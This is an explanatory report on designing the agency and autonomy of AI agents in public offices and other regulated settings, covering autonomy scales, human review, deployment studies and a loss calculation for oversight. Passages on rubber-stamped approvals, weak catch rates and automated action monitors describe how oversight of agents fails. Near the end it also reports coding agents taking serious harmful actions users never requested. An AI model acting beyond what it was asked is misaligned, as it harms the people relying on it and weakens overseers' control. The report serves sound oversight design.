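# Managing the agency and autonomy of AI agents in regulated settings

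## AI agents, their tools and what makes a setting regulated

An AI agent is a system that uses an AI model to pursue a task over several steps. It acts through tools, which are software functions that read or change something outside the model. A public office, a bank or a hospital can give an agent work that clerks used to do, such as sorting mail, collecting the papers for a case or updating a record. Bracken (2026), in *IRS eyes agentic AI tool to help staffers process potential fraud cases*, reports that the US tax agency is piloting an agentic tool for the "rote" tasks that staff face once a possible fraud case comes up.

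Much of this work takes place in a regulated setting, an activity in which law or a supervisor prescribes who may decide, which records the organisation must keep and how a person can contest the outcome. Anyone designing an agent for such a setting must decide on its agency, which is what it can perceive and affect with its tools and the data it can reach, and its autonomy, which is how far it works without a person.

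### One letter through a public office

Suppose a resident writes to a city office to object to the refusal of a parking permit. The letter also gives a new address and mentions, in its last paragraph, that the writer drives a disabled parent to hospital every week. A scanner turns the page into text, and a program passes the text to a large language model, which is trained on huge amounts of writing and produces text in response to text. The program also sends the model a list of the office's units, descriptions of three tools (one looks up a case, one fetches a document from it, and one sends an email), and instructions to find the responsible unit and forward the letter.

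The model can reach the case register only through a tool call, a structured request that names a tool and fills in its inputs. Here, the call names the lookup tool and gives the reference number at the top of the letter. *How tool use works*, a developer guide from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, states that "the model never runs anything on its own." The model receives each tool's description and results, but not its code. The office's own software picks up the request, runs the query and adds the result to the conversation. The model may then make another call, and the loop repeats until it gives a final answer or the run stops for another reason, such as a length limit.

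For the parking letter, the lookup returns an open permit file, and a second call fetches the refusal. The model then writes a short summary, proposes sending the letter to the unit that handles permit objections and calls the email tool, and the software forwards the letter. Only the email call changes anything outside the conversation. All three calls go through ordinary software, which the office can log, configure or switch off regardless of the model's output.

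The case register in this story is a system of record, the database or file that an organisation treats as the authoritative version of the facts. With a fourth tool that writes to the register, the agent could also commit changes, which means making them authoritative. Committing is a much bigger step than emailing. A clerk who receives a misdirected email can forward it, but a register entry reading "objection withdrawn" changes what everyone else in the office takes to be true. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital regulator, likewise distinguishes agents that can only retrieve information from a system from agents that can modify it.

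### How agents differ from chatbots and from older automation

The term "AI agent" has no legal definition, according to *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, a European Commission guidance page on the EU's main AI law. The page reports broad agreement only that an agent receives input from its environment and takes actions that may affect that environment. The Commission still considers the Act's existing definitions wide enough to cover agents.

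Researchers disagree more sharply about what counts as an agent. *Forms of LLM-Integrated Applications from LLM-Chats to Autonomous AI Agent System* (2026) reports that some authors use the term for any component that answers a prompt, while others require tools, planning or some control over the order of steps. The paper itself adopts the first definition, with or without tools. That is too broad for an office that must answer for what its software does, because it covers both a text summariser and a system with write access to the register. The OECD's *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is* offers a more suitable definition, describing an agent as a system that perceives and acts on its environment with a degree of autonomy, using tools as needed. The OECD reserves "agentic AI" for several coordinated agents that work over longer periods, though many writers use it interchangeably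 with "AI agent".

A chatbot running on the same model could read the parking letter and name the same unit, but nothing would happen until a clerk acted on the answer. Chatbots can still cause harm, but only when a person acts on what they say. *A Technical Typology of AI Systems in Public Administration* (Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues, 2026) cites New York City's MyCity assistant, which wrongly suggested to business owners that they could legally take a cut of their workers' tips. Workers would lose money only if an employer followed that advice. An agent acts without this intervening person unless its designers deliberately keep one. Rystrøm and colleagues conclude that oversight must also change, from checking individual outputs afterwards to monitoring a process and intervening while it runs.

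Software that acts without a clerk is much older than language models. The same typology has a class of hand-coded systems, whose rules people write directly in code. Its examples are Florida's ACCESS, Texas's TIERS and California's CalWIN, which determine eligibility for benefits. Programs of this kind can change records too, but an agent differs from them because programmers have not fixed its steps in advance. A rule-based mail sorter might send every letter with a permit number to the permit desk, whether the letter is an objection, a change of address or a thank-you note. The agent fetched the refusal because of what the first lookup returned. An office would want an agent for this flexibility, but it also makes the agent less predictable, because nobody can tell beforehand which tools it will call for a given letter.

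The older systems have risks too, so they are not a safe baseline. Rystrøm and colleagues point out that thousands of interacting rules can be too complex for anyone to understand, and that even a perfectly legible rule can discriminate. Their example is a rule that rejects applicants with more than six months of continuous unemployment, which may exclude women who took maternity leave. The state benefit platforms typically failed because rules were coded wrongly or the software distorted policy. But an auditor who finds a wrong rule can correct it for every later case, whereas there may be no faulty line of code to repair when an agent misreads a letter.

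IMDA observes that most business deployments mix fixed rules with some autonomy. *Building effective agents*, an Anthropic engineering post by Erik Schluntz and Barry Zhang, distinguishes workflows, in which code fixes the steps and calls the model at set points, from agents, in which the model directs its own steps and tool use. An office could build mail sorting either way. In a workflow, the software would always run the lookup, prompt the model to choose a unit and send the result. Schluntz and Zhang recommend the simplest design that does the job, and they say workflows are more predictable and consistent on well-defined tasks. Designers therefore need to decide which steps to leave to the model, and routine letters may need very few.

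A service can also change from one kind to another while keeping its name. Estonia's Bürokratt began as a hand-coded chatbot. Its developers are now adding a language model that queries the state's data infrastructure to answer harder questions, and the long-term plan is for the service to coordinate the AI agents of different government agencies.

### What regulation adds

The law assigns the power to decide the resident's objection, so the objection cannot go to whoever is free or to the cheapest software. German federal law, as reproduced in Lexmea's *VwVfG Verwaltungsverfahrensgesetz*, permits a fully automated administrative decision only where a legal provision allows it and the office has neither discretion nor room for judgement.

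Bavaria's administrative procedure act, the *BayVwVfG*, requires an office to state the main factual and legal reasons for a written or electronic decision. If the office had discretion, it should also state the considerations it started from. One exception is a decision that grants what the applicant asked for and does not interfere with anyone else's rights, so an office may be able to grant a permit without giving reasons, though it must give them when it refuses one.

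In the United States, agencies compile a record of the information they considered, the alternatives they evaluated and the reasons for their choice, and courts review that record for rationality and legality. *Administrative Law's Fourth Settlement* (2026) argues that AI upsets this arrangement because whatever "reasons" a model has for an output lie in internal activity that people cannot yet reliably interpret. Explanations that a model gives when prompted can sound authoritative without reflecting the actual basis of the output, a problem that Rystrøm and colleagues connect with people's tendency to over-trust automated advice. A log of the agent's tool calls is more reliable evidence of which files it opened, what came back and what it sent. But the log does not give the reasons a court would need to understand why an office refused a permit.

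Forwarding a letter is not a decision in this legal sense, but the duties above can still matter for a mail-sorting agent, because preparatory work shapes what the decision-maker sees. Rystrøm, Schmitz and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Benchmarks Fail Public Sector Requirements*, argue that even agents that only compile evidence or help with compliance make small discretionary choices about what to include and how to present it. If the summary of the parking letter drops the sentence about the disabled parent, the official who rules on the objection may never weigh it. The statement of reasons would then look complete but omit the most important fact.

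Rights of appeal let the resident challenge the result. They depend on the duties to give reasons and keep records, because without those there is little to dispute or check. Liability determines who answers for a mistake or pays for it. Using an agent means that more parties might be responsible, including the official who relied on the output, the agency that deployed the system and the vendor that built it. Scholars of public administration still disagree about who should be responsible. The same elements apply to banks and hospitals in other forms. A bank may have to justify its lending to a financial supervisor, and a hospital may have to defend a treatment against a negligence claim.

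### Why errors are costly to undo

A database administrator can usually restore an earlier value in a few minutes, but an official decision that has reached a citizen is harder to reverse because it has legal effects of its own. Mohr Siebeck (2026), a German law publisher, uses the case of an unlawfully granted subsidy to explain that, for legal certainty, even an unlawful decision generally becomes final unless it is void or one of a few other grounds ends its effect. Withdrawing a decision is the exception and needs its own legal basis.

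Under Article 48 of the *BayVwVfG*, an office that learns of facts justifying withdrawal has one year from that moment to act, with a narrow exception. Withdrawal may also require compensation. For example, the office might grant the parking permit by mistake, and the resident might give up a rented garage because of it. If the office then withdraws the permit, and the resident's reliance deserves protection when weighed against the public interest, the office may have to compensate the resident's loss, up to the value of keeping the permit. A wrongful refusal can also stand if the resident doesn't object in time.

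Speed makes these problems worse. Agents can take several consequential actions in quick succession before a person notices, which Rystrøm and colleagues list among the marks of autonomy. An agent that misunderstands a rule can therefore issue wrong decisions much faster than a clerk who makes the same mistake. By the time the first complaint arrives, there may be hundreds of wrong entries, and other offices may have copied some of them. Correcting the agent does not correct the decisions it has already issued, and staff may have to reopen each one separately.

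### Six tactics and where they come from

Designers can respond by making errors easier to catch before they take effect, or the agent's actions easier to reverse. *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* (Safin and Balta, 2026) sorts the available measures into six tactics, three for each of the two dimensions.

The tactics for autonomy determine when a person steps in. A checkpoint pauses the agent for review at a set step, whatever it has produced. Escalation pauses the agent and hands the case to a person when a trigger occurs, such as low confidence in the proposed unit. Delegation passes a sub-task to another agent instead of a person, so it raises autonomy, while checkpoints and escalation lower it.

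Tool provisioning, tool fencing and write staging control an agent's agency. Tool provisioning adds or removes the agent's tools. Tool fencing limits the targets or values that a tool accepts, and the tool itself enforces the limit, so a model's request outside the limit fails. With write staging, the agent writes to a draft or pending layer, and a separate step must promote the draft before it becomes authoritative.

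Safin and Balta work at fortiss, the Bavarian state's research institute for software-intensive systems. Their conceptual paper places agency and autonomy on separate five-level scales and applies the tactics to two worked examples: a document-sorting system similar to the one imagined here, and a tool that matches project ideas to public funding programmes. It reports no error rates, review times or costs for either. They call the set of tactics illustrative rather than exhaustive, and leave open how well it would apply to other legal regimes and kinds of organisation.

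Safin and Balta's individual measures also appear elsewhere. IMDA's guidance, which it revised after feedback from more than 60 companies, separates an agent's range of actions from its autonomy, and it recommends limiting tools and requiring human approval before high-stakes or irreversible steps. This overlap is decent evidence that people who deploy agents use the same controls, but it doesn't show how many errors the controls stop, and Safin and Balta give no figures for this.

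## What an agent can do and how far it acts alone

A designer needs to distinguish an agent's agency, which is what it can do, from its autonomy, which is how far it acts alone, because an office changes them in different ways. Removing the email tool from the agent that handled the parking letter reduces what the agent can do. If the office instead keeps the tool but makes a clerk confirm each email, the agent can do as much as before but does less of it alone. Some researchers have used the two terms interchangeably, and people often call an agent "autonomous" when they mean that it can do a lot.

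### Two settings that vary independently

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user's involvement, which can range from direct control to light supervision. The paper treats autonomy as a design choice, since developers can set the same model with the same tools either to check with the user before every step or to finish the task without checking. It defines agency as the capacity to form an intention for an action and carry it out. It uses "intention" loosely, for whatever prompts the action, because some people deny that software can intend anything.

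That definition of agency is hard to apply to a mail sorter. Safin and Balta define agency more practically, as what an agent can perceive and affect, and this is the definition used so far.

Feng and colleagues use two imaginary agents to show that neither high agency nor high autonomy requires the other. The first can only call a calculator, so its agency is low, but its autonomy is high because it runs continuously in the background and works through large volumes of calculations without supervision. The second has many tools but keeps asking its user for feedback before going further, so it has more agency and less autonomy than the first.

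*How are AI agents used?* (Stein, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, makes the same distinction between an agent's "action space", which its tools define, and its autonomy, which depends on how people configure it. Voice assistants such as Siri and Alexa ask for the user's input at most steps, while a coding agent can complete many steps from a single prompt.

An agent's skill is also separate from its autonomy. Feng and colleagues point out that developers can make a very capable agent consult its user constantly, and can let a much weaker one run alone on a simple, well-defined task. An office therefore can't infer from a high benchmark score how much autonomy an agent has or should have.

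Safin and Balta add two refinements to the idea of agency. The first is that agency depends on the task, so an extra tool raises it only if the tool lets the agent accomplish something new for that task. A second way to search the same case register would not raise the mail sorter's agency. Even read-only access to the social services files would raise it if the files helped the sorter with the letters.

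Their other refinement is to count reversibility as part of agency. Whether someone can undo an action depends on what the tool does and how hard a rollback is in practice, regardless of who authorised it. If a clerk approves the register entry "objection withdrawn", the agent has acted with less autonomy, but the entry is just as hard to undo.

### Five levels of each

Older automation scales, such as the car industry's levels of driving automation, grade a system by how much of the task it performs. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) also describes a scale based on the AI's role, from tool to fully autonomous agent. Feng and colleagues base their five levels on the user's role, which suits a regulated setting, where an organisation has to know what its staff are supposed to do. Safin and Balta adapted Feng and colleagues' scale and added five levels of agency.

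| Level | Autonomy: the user's role | Agency: what the agent can reach or change |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: plans the work and calls on the agent for single sub-tasks | Model-only: reasons, drafts and summarises from the text it receives |
| 2 | Collaborator: shares the planning and the work, and can edit or take over | Internal agent: uses safe local tools, such as a form checker, with no access to external systems |
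| 3 | Consultant: gives direction and feedback while the agent does most of the work | Read-only agent: searches external sources and records but cannot change them |
| 4 | Approver: signs off consequential actions and helps when the agent is stuck | Reversible writes: creates drafts, pending records and other changes that are cheap to undo |
| 5 | Observer: monitors an agent that carries out the whole task | Committed writes: makes payments, final submissions and authoritative record updates that are costly to undo |

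The levels in the two columns are independent, so an agent with level 5 agency can work at level 1 autonomy, and vice versa. The agency levels are cumulative, so an agent that can commit changes can normally also read and draft.

Feng and colleagues describe how one agent, with the same model, tools and computer, would handle the same research request at each level, to show that autonomy can change while everything else stays fixed. The parking letter can illustrate the same point. At level 1, a clerk reads the letter, decides that the earlier refusal matters and asks the agent to fetch it. At level 2, the clerk and the agent divide the work, and the clerk can rewrite the summary or take over at any point. At level 3, the agent plans the steps and asks the clerk about doubtful points. The clerk can request changes but may have no way to edit the summary or take control.

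At level 4, the agent prepares everything and stops only if it gets stuck or reaches an action that needs approval, such as sending the email. At level 5, it sends the email too, and the clerk can read about it in the log. From level 1 to level 5, the clerk gradually loses the ability to shape the work as well as chances to say no. By level 4, the clerk may first see the case when it is nearly finished.

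Feng and colleagues consider level 1 well suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and level 4 ideal for tasks with many lower-stakes decisions. This is in some tension with the common advice to require approval before high-stakes actions. An official who only approves may know too little about the case to judge it, whereas an operator has worked through the case. Safin and Balta nevertheless use a fairly consequential example for level 4, an agent that prepares a complete case file and waits for sign-off before writing to the record.

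Safin and Balta also place four example configurations on a chart of the two dimensions:

- **Baseline** (low agency, low autonomy). A person supplies the text of a document, gets a plain-language summary back and carries it to the next system by hand. The agent retrieves nothing and changes nothing.
- **Supertool** (high agency, low autonomy). The agent can update a database record or send a formal notification, but a person triggers each step.
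- **Autonomous monitor** (read-only agency, high autonomy). The agent continuously scans new legislation, writes briefings and posts them to an internal dashboard, while a supervisor reads them and watches for exceptions.
- **Transformative agent** (high agency, high autonomy). The agent carries out a whole procurement or contract filing and writes to authoritative records at every step. A person monitors it and may intervene, but does not sign off individual actions.

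The monitor mostly reads data, but posting a briefing is a small write. Safin and Balta still consider the monitor low-risk because it cannot alter any system of record. A wrong briefing could mislead the supervisor, but official records would change only if someone acted on it. The calculator agent would sit near the monitor on the chart, with even less agency.

### Where a level number can mislead

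On the agency scale, an agent that can only read ranks below one that can save a draft. That order makes sense if the main worry is a wrong entry in a register, but it works badly for privacy. A read-only agent could open the parking file, find the medical details of the resident's parent and include them in a summary for someone with no right to see them. The register would still be correct, but the office couldn't take back what that person had learned, whereas a clerk can delete a bad draft.

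An agent that only looks things up can be rated riskier than one that moves money. For Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a Claude model rated groups of similar agent actions for risk on a scale from 1 to 10. Retrieving and displaying patients' medical records averaged 4.4, while autonomous cryptocurrency trading averaged 2.2. These are rough comparative scores, and some of the trades may not have been real. Access to confidential data is common. In a survey for *Measuring Agents in Production*, Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026) found that 69% of deployed agents retrieve it.

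The agency scale also leaves out breadth. Level 4 covers both an agent that can edit one type of draft and an agent that can edit every draft in the office. Stein treats breadth as a separate attribute of tools. A narrow tool might only fetch data through one interface, while a general-purpose tool, such as control of a web browser or a mouse, lets the agent attempt a wide range of computer tasks. If an office gives its mail sorter a browser instead of an email tool, and the browser has an open session in the case register, the agent may have level 5 agency without anyone having decided to grant it.

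The levels can also vary within a single workflow. In Safin and Balta's example of matching projects to public funding, an agent turns each programme's written criteria into executable rules and saves them to a database. Nobody signs off the individual rules, so this stage has level 4 agency and level 5 autonomy. When an applicant later searches for funding, the system pauses so they can correct its description of their project, which lowers autonomy to level 4. Labelling the whole service "level 4" would hide the fact that nobody checks the individual eligibility rules.

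Commercial products vary in the same way. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, place OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent anywhere from level 2 to level 4, depending on the request. They warn that users of chat products with such a range may not foresee which requests will trigger actions with real consequences. An office would do better to assign a level to each step of its process than to the product it buys.

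Level 5 has two meanings. Feng and colleagues' observer can read activity logs and use an emergency off switch, but cannot give input or change the agent's course. Safin and Balta's observer can intervene, and their example has a supervisor who reviews flagged exceptions. Feng and colleagues would probably put that system at level 4, where the agent turns to an approver when it cannot resolve a problem. The difference matters to an office that wants to stop one misdirected letter without shutting down the whole mail service. If a contract or risk assessment gives only "level 5", it is unclear which of these controls the staff will have.

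Feng and colleagues also define the user as whoever makes the initial request, including another AI agent. An agent that asks a second agent to approve every step could therefore have low autonomy even if no person ever saw the case. This definition may be useful to engineers who design multi-agent systems, but it would be misleading for a public office because neither agent can be held accountable for the decision. It is safer for the office to count only human involvement.

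The scales describe how designers intended an agent to work, but staff may not follow the design. If a clerk approves every email without reading it, an agent designed for level 4 is in practice working at level 5. Feng and colleagues list such "rubber stamping" as an open problem for approvers. Anthropic's study allows for this by defining autonomy more loosely, as a characteristic of each deployment shaped by the model, the user and the product.

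People may supervise an agent less closely than its default settings allow. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its requests for permission. Most of those requests are probably for safe, routine commands, so the figure doesn't prove that people approve without looking. But 25% of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips the requests, and 62% of users have used that mode or told the agent to stop asking about shell commands, which are typed instructions to the computer.

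Anthropic published those figures to explain why it was changing the default. Since August 2026, new sessions on most of its individual and team plans have used an automated check that reviews each action and blocks risky ones. People now approve far fewer actions, which raises the autonomy level on either version of the scale. The level measures how much people are involved rather than how safe the agent is, so it rises even though each action may now get a more consistent check.

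### Where deployed agents sit

Staufer and colleagues graded 30 prominent agents, as they stood at the end of 2025, on the scale by Feng, who also co-wrote the Index. Chat assistants mostly worked at levels 1 to 3, taking a turn and then waiting for the next prompt. Browser agents, which click and type on web pages, worked at levels 4 and 5. Two of the five browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use, gave users no easy way to steer them once a task had begun.

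The 13 business platforms are closest to what a public office or a bank might buy, and their autonomy rises sharply between set-up and use. During set-up, employees choose the triggers, actions and limits, sometimes with AI help at levels 1 or 2. Once running, the agents often work at levels 3 to 5. A new email or a change in a database can start them, and on six of the platforms they can then carry out the task without human involvement. The employees' decisions about how an agent should behave may be months old by the time it handles a particular case.

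HubSpot's Breeze shows how much an agent's autonomy depends on its configuration. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, but customers can let automatically triggered agents run without it. It is also one of four products in the Index that can run autonomously but have no documented way for a user to stop them. Feng and colleagues consider an off switch essential even at level 5, so an office should confirm that one exists before buying. On some other business platforms, users can only stop all agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

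These grades describe what products allow more than what customers do with them. Staufer and colleagues worked from public documents, websites and demos, and did not test how the agents behaved. Only four developers sent substantive comments. For platforms that let customers build agents, they recorded the most capable version a customer could readily configure. They also left out internal company systems and agents for a single domain, including many of the tools a hospital or tax office would use.

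Between April and November 2025, Pan and colleagues interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners about AI agents. Of those surveyed, 86 had systems in production or pilot use. Among the 60 who answered a question about how many steps their agent takes before a person intervenes, 68% said at most ten and 47% said fewer than five. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams use workflows whose structure people defined in advance. For example, one agent that helps clinicians obtain insurance approval always looks up the coverage, reviews medical necessity and identifies risks, in that order. It works autonomously within each step but cannot choose different goals.

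The teams also limited agency. One agent investigates software failures and writes bug reports for engineers but cannot change the live system. Others have write access only inside a sandbox, an isolated copy where software checks their work before it reaches the live system. Another agent has the same access rights as the employee using it. Only one of the 20 teams lets its agent explore freely, and that agent is confined to a sandbox.

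These findings make the high grades in the Index look less alarming, since many organisations seem to use less autonomy than their products allow. But the sample probably leans towards careful or successful teams. Pan and colleagues recruited largely through professional networks and events, companies could decline interviews, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They present the results as evidence of how practitioners work, not as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. The number of steps is also a crude measure of autonomy, because a single unreviewed entry in the register may do more harm than ten lookups made before a clerk sees the parking letter.

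Stein's data suggest that agents are gaining agency. Stein sorted 177,436 publicly available tools into tools for perceiving, reasoning and acting, and used downloads to estimate each type's popularity. The share of action tools rose from 27% in November 2024 to 65% in February 2026, mainly because of general-purpose tools that let an agent operate a computer or browser. Downloads do not measure whether agents used the tools, and Stein cautions that the data may mostly reflect what developers are trying out. Software work accounts for about 90% of the downloads and office and administrative occupations for about 1%, so the trend may be weak evidence about public offices.

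### Anthropic's study of agents in use

Anthropic's February 2026 study complements surveys and product documents with usage records from two sources. The first is the company's public API, through which other organisations' software calls its models. These records cover thousands of customers, but Anthropic could not reliably link separate requests from the same agent, so it analysed each tool call on its own. The second source is Claude Code, where the researchers could follow whole sessions but almost all the work is programming.

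Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API and had a Claude model label them. Anthropic estimated that 80% came from agents with at least one apparent safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person appeared to be involved in some way in 73% of the calls, and only 0.8% of the actions appeared irreversible. Its example of an irreversible action is sending an email to a customer, which others might classify differently.

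The figure for human involvement is probably too high. Anthropic checked the model's labels by hand and found that the "no involvement" labels were nearly always right, but that the model sometimes labeled a case as involving a human when none was involved. Text written by a person can look like supervision even if that person is not steering the agent. For example, a resident wrote the parking letter but has no control over how the agent sorts it. Real involvement could also be anything from careful review to a single instruction at the start.

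The 0.8% is only partly reassuring, because it still amounts to about 8,000 calls in the sample and it measures calls rather than cases. If an agent makes 30 lookups for each application and then submits an irreversible decision, only about 3% of its calls are irreversible, but every applicant is affected by one. The sample also gives more weight to agents that make many calls, such as coding agents that repeatedly edit files, and nearly half of it is software engineering.

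Anthropic also compared risk with autonomy across groups of similar actions. Most groups were low-risk, but their autonomy varied much more. Only a few combined high risk with high autonomy, and many of the riskiest appeared to be security tests. People had some involvement in 87% of calls for the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, but in only 67% for highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical as the number of steps grows, and that experienced users may take on more of the complex tasks. People seem to supervise complex tasks less closely, even though errors in them might be harder to spot.

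A turn in Claude Code lasts until the agent finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts it. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across releases of new models, so greater capability is unlikely to be the only cause. Among Anthropic's staff, average human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than people give them.

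Users also changed how they supervised the agent as they gained experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let it run with full automatic approval about 20% of the time, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. But experienced users also interrupted it more often, in around 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a move from approving each action to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. This kind of supervision doesn't fit neatly at any level of Feng and colleagues' scale, because the user is no longer an approver but can still redirect the agent, which an observer on the scale cannot do.

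The shift may have other explanations. Experienced users may attempt harder tasks that need more correction. Claude Code also asked for approval of every action by default at the time, so some of the shift may only reflect people changing a setting they disliked. The study also doesn't show whether the interruptions came in time to prevent mistakes. Anthropic nevertheless argues that rules requiring people to approve every action would create friction without necessarily making agents safer.

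Regulated organisations should be cautious about applying that conclusion to themselves. The data come from one provider, which sells the agents, and privacy rules prevented its researchers from inspecting the records by hand. They could not see whether customers had someone review the agent's work afterwards, and could not always tell real work from tests. The evidence on experienced users is almost entirely about programming, where a person can run the code to see whether it works. A clerk overseeing a mail-sorting agent has no such test, and may learn that a letter went to the wrong unit only when someone there sends it back. Anthropic acknowledges that checking an agent's output in law, medicine or finance may take significant effort, and sometimes as much expertise as producing it.

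## Does more autonomy require less agency?

Developers can set an agent's agency and autonomy separately, but some combinations are much riskier than others. Safin and Balta argue that in regulated settings each dimension limits the other, so an agent that works with less human involvement should also be able to do less. Their argument comes down to five steps:

1. Agents make errors.
2. People who review an agent's work catch some of these errors before they do damage.
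3. The more autonomy an agent has, the fewer chances people get to catch its errors.
4. An error that nobody catches costs more when the agent's actions reach further. A wrong entry in a case register does more damage than a wrong sentence in a draft.
5. Designers must therefore reduce an agent's agency as they raise its autonomy, or the losses will become unacceptable.

By the same reasoning, an agent can have powerful tools if a clerk triggers every step, which is why Safin and Balta consider the "supertool" viable. Legal duties to involve a person are a separate reason to link agency and autonomy in this way.

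Safin and Balta sketch the relationship between agency and autonomy as curves on a chart. All configurations on one curve have the same "operational viability", so an organisation has no reason to prefer one to another under its compliance rules. The curves are qualitative: Safin and Balta did not fit them to data, they assume no formal relationship between the dimensions, and they say that applying the curves to a real deployment needs further empirical work. Viability covers usefulness as well as risk. The baseline agent, which only summarises text that a person supplies, can do little harm, but they give it negligible viability because it saves so little work.

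### The argument as a calculation

A rough formula makes the trade-off easier to examine:

Expected uncaught loss = actions × error rate × (1 − catch rate) × loss per error

The catch rate is the share of the agent's errors that a reviewer notices and stops. Autonomy mainly affects the catch rate, and agency mainly affects the loss per error. Suppose that an office's agent takes 10,000 actions a month and gets 1% of them wrong, and that each uncaught error costs 200 euros.

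| Design | Errors that get through | Loss per error | Monthly loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | €200 | €20,000 |
| Review that catches 80% of errors | 20 | €200 | €4,000 |
| No review, but write staging makes errors cheaper | 100 | €40 | €4,000 |
| Review that catches 13.6% of errors | 86.4 | €200 | €17,280 |
| No review, but an error rate of 0.2% | 20 | €200 | €4,000 |

Good review and write staging reduce the loss by the same amount here, the kind of exchange that Safin and Balta's curves describe. If the office can accept a loss of 4,000 euros a month and its reviewers catch 80% of errors, it can give the agent tools whose errors cost 200 euros each. Without review, it would have to reduce that cost to 40 euros. Staging alone doesn't achieve this reduction. A bad draft is easy to discard, but someone or something still has to notice the problem before the draft becomes authoritative.

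The argument's conclusion doesn't strictly follow. In the design with the lower error rate, the agent could keep all its tools and work without reviewers, and the office would still lose only 4,000 euros. More autonomy requires less agency only if the error rate stays the same and nothing else replaces the reviewer.

Greater agency also does not necessarily lead to greater loss. Giving the mail sorter read access to more files raises its agency, but may lower its error rate by helping it choose the right unit. The argument is most convincing for tools that make hard-to-undo changes and weaker for tools that only read, although those can still breach privacy.

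### What review catches and what it costs

The catch rate of 13.6% comes from a study in which Anthropic paid testers to use a coding agent and slipped one dangerous command into each session. The rate may not apply to clerks in a public office, but the savings from review depend heavily on it. At 13.6%, review saves the office only 2,720 euros a month.

With such weak review, removing the reviewers would make little difference, so raising the agent's autonomy would barely affect how much agency the office could accept. To keep losses within 4,000 euros a month, the office would have to limit the loss per error to about 46 euros with the reviewers and 40 euros without them. It should therefore have restricted the agent's tools while the reviewers were still in place. It would be dangerous to give the agent powerful tools on the assumption that reviewers catch 80% of its errors.

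Review is worthwhile only if the error rate, multiplied by the catch rate and the loss per error, exceeds the cost of checking one action. In the example, that product is 1.60 euros per action when reviewers catch 80% of errors and about 27 cents when they catch 13.6%. If a clerk's time costs 30 euros an hour, the office could justify spending about three minutes on each check in the first case and about half a minute in the second, which is probably too short to read a letter properly, let alone compare it with the file.

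Reviewers can also introduce errors, which the formula above ignores. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends recording how often reviewers unnecessarily change correct outputs, as well as how often they correct or accept wrong ones. If reviewers wrongly altered 0.2% of the 9,900 correct actions, they would create about 20 new errors. At 200 euros each, these would cost nearly 4,000 euros, more than the review saves at a catch rate of 13.6%.

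Staff time sets another limit. Reviewing 10,000 actions a month at three minutes each takes 500 hours, the work of roughly three full-time clerks. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) points out that in software, review capacity does not grow just because agents produce more work. An office that doubles its agent's output without adding reviewers will have to accept a backlog or quicker checks.

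Offices can save time by reviewing only some cases, but the saving depends on how well they can tell which answers are likely to be wrong. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 16 agent systems on 750 questions about patient records, such as whether a patient developed a kidney injury after a scan. Two of the systems had almost the same accuracy on their own, 72.8% and 72.5%. To reach a target of 76%, people would have had to review 39.2% of the first system's cases but only 29.6% of the second's, a difference of 960 reviews per 10,000 cases. These figures depend on assumptions about how well reviewers perform, and 76% would be a low target for official decisions. But they show that an agent's accuracy alone doesn't determine how much autonomy an office can give it.

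### Whether autonomy removes the check

Greater autonomy can weaken review even when a person stays formally involved. In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an automated system erodes the skills and attention it requires. They draw on an "irony of automation" that the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described in 1983: the more a system does, the less practice its operators get, and the less prepared they are when they need to step in. A clerk who has spent two years only approving the agent's choices may no longer remember which unit handles an unusual objection.

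One objection is that people will adapt, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi reply that a search engine returns something to evaluate, whereas an agent's user has to authorise actions in a plan that is already under way. Their evidence comes from research into automation and chatbots, early studies of coding agents and users' own accounts. It supports the claim that the catch rate declines over time, but doesn't show how large or fast the decline would be in an office.

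An agent can work with less human involvement and still have its actions checked if software replaces the human reviewer. Anthropic compared Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had already flagged. Serious harmful actions that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those where an automated check reviewed each action.

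The comparison has weaknesses. A model graded the harm, all the sessions were suspicious to begin with, and people using the automated check may have done different kinds of work. Anthropic also sells the product. Still, the result is a counterexample to the inference that having fewer people check means catching fewer errors. It is more doubtful whether an automated check would work as well on a misread letter in an office as on a destructive computer command, because an email to the wrong unit looks like any other email and lacks the obvious danger of a command that deletes a database.

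### Errors that spread and rare disasters

The formula treats each error as separate, with a fixed loss, but an agent can build on its own mistakes. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) distinguishes contamination, in which an agent keeps and reuses a faulty result, from a cascade, in which one error influences several later events. For example, if the mail sorter records the wrong new address for the resident, later letters about the permit and the disabled parent may all go there. A more autonomous agent takes more steps before anyone checks its work, so both the number of uncaught errors and the loss from each can rise. The case for limiting agency is therefore stronger than the formula suggests.

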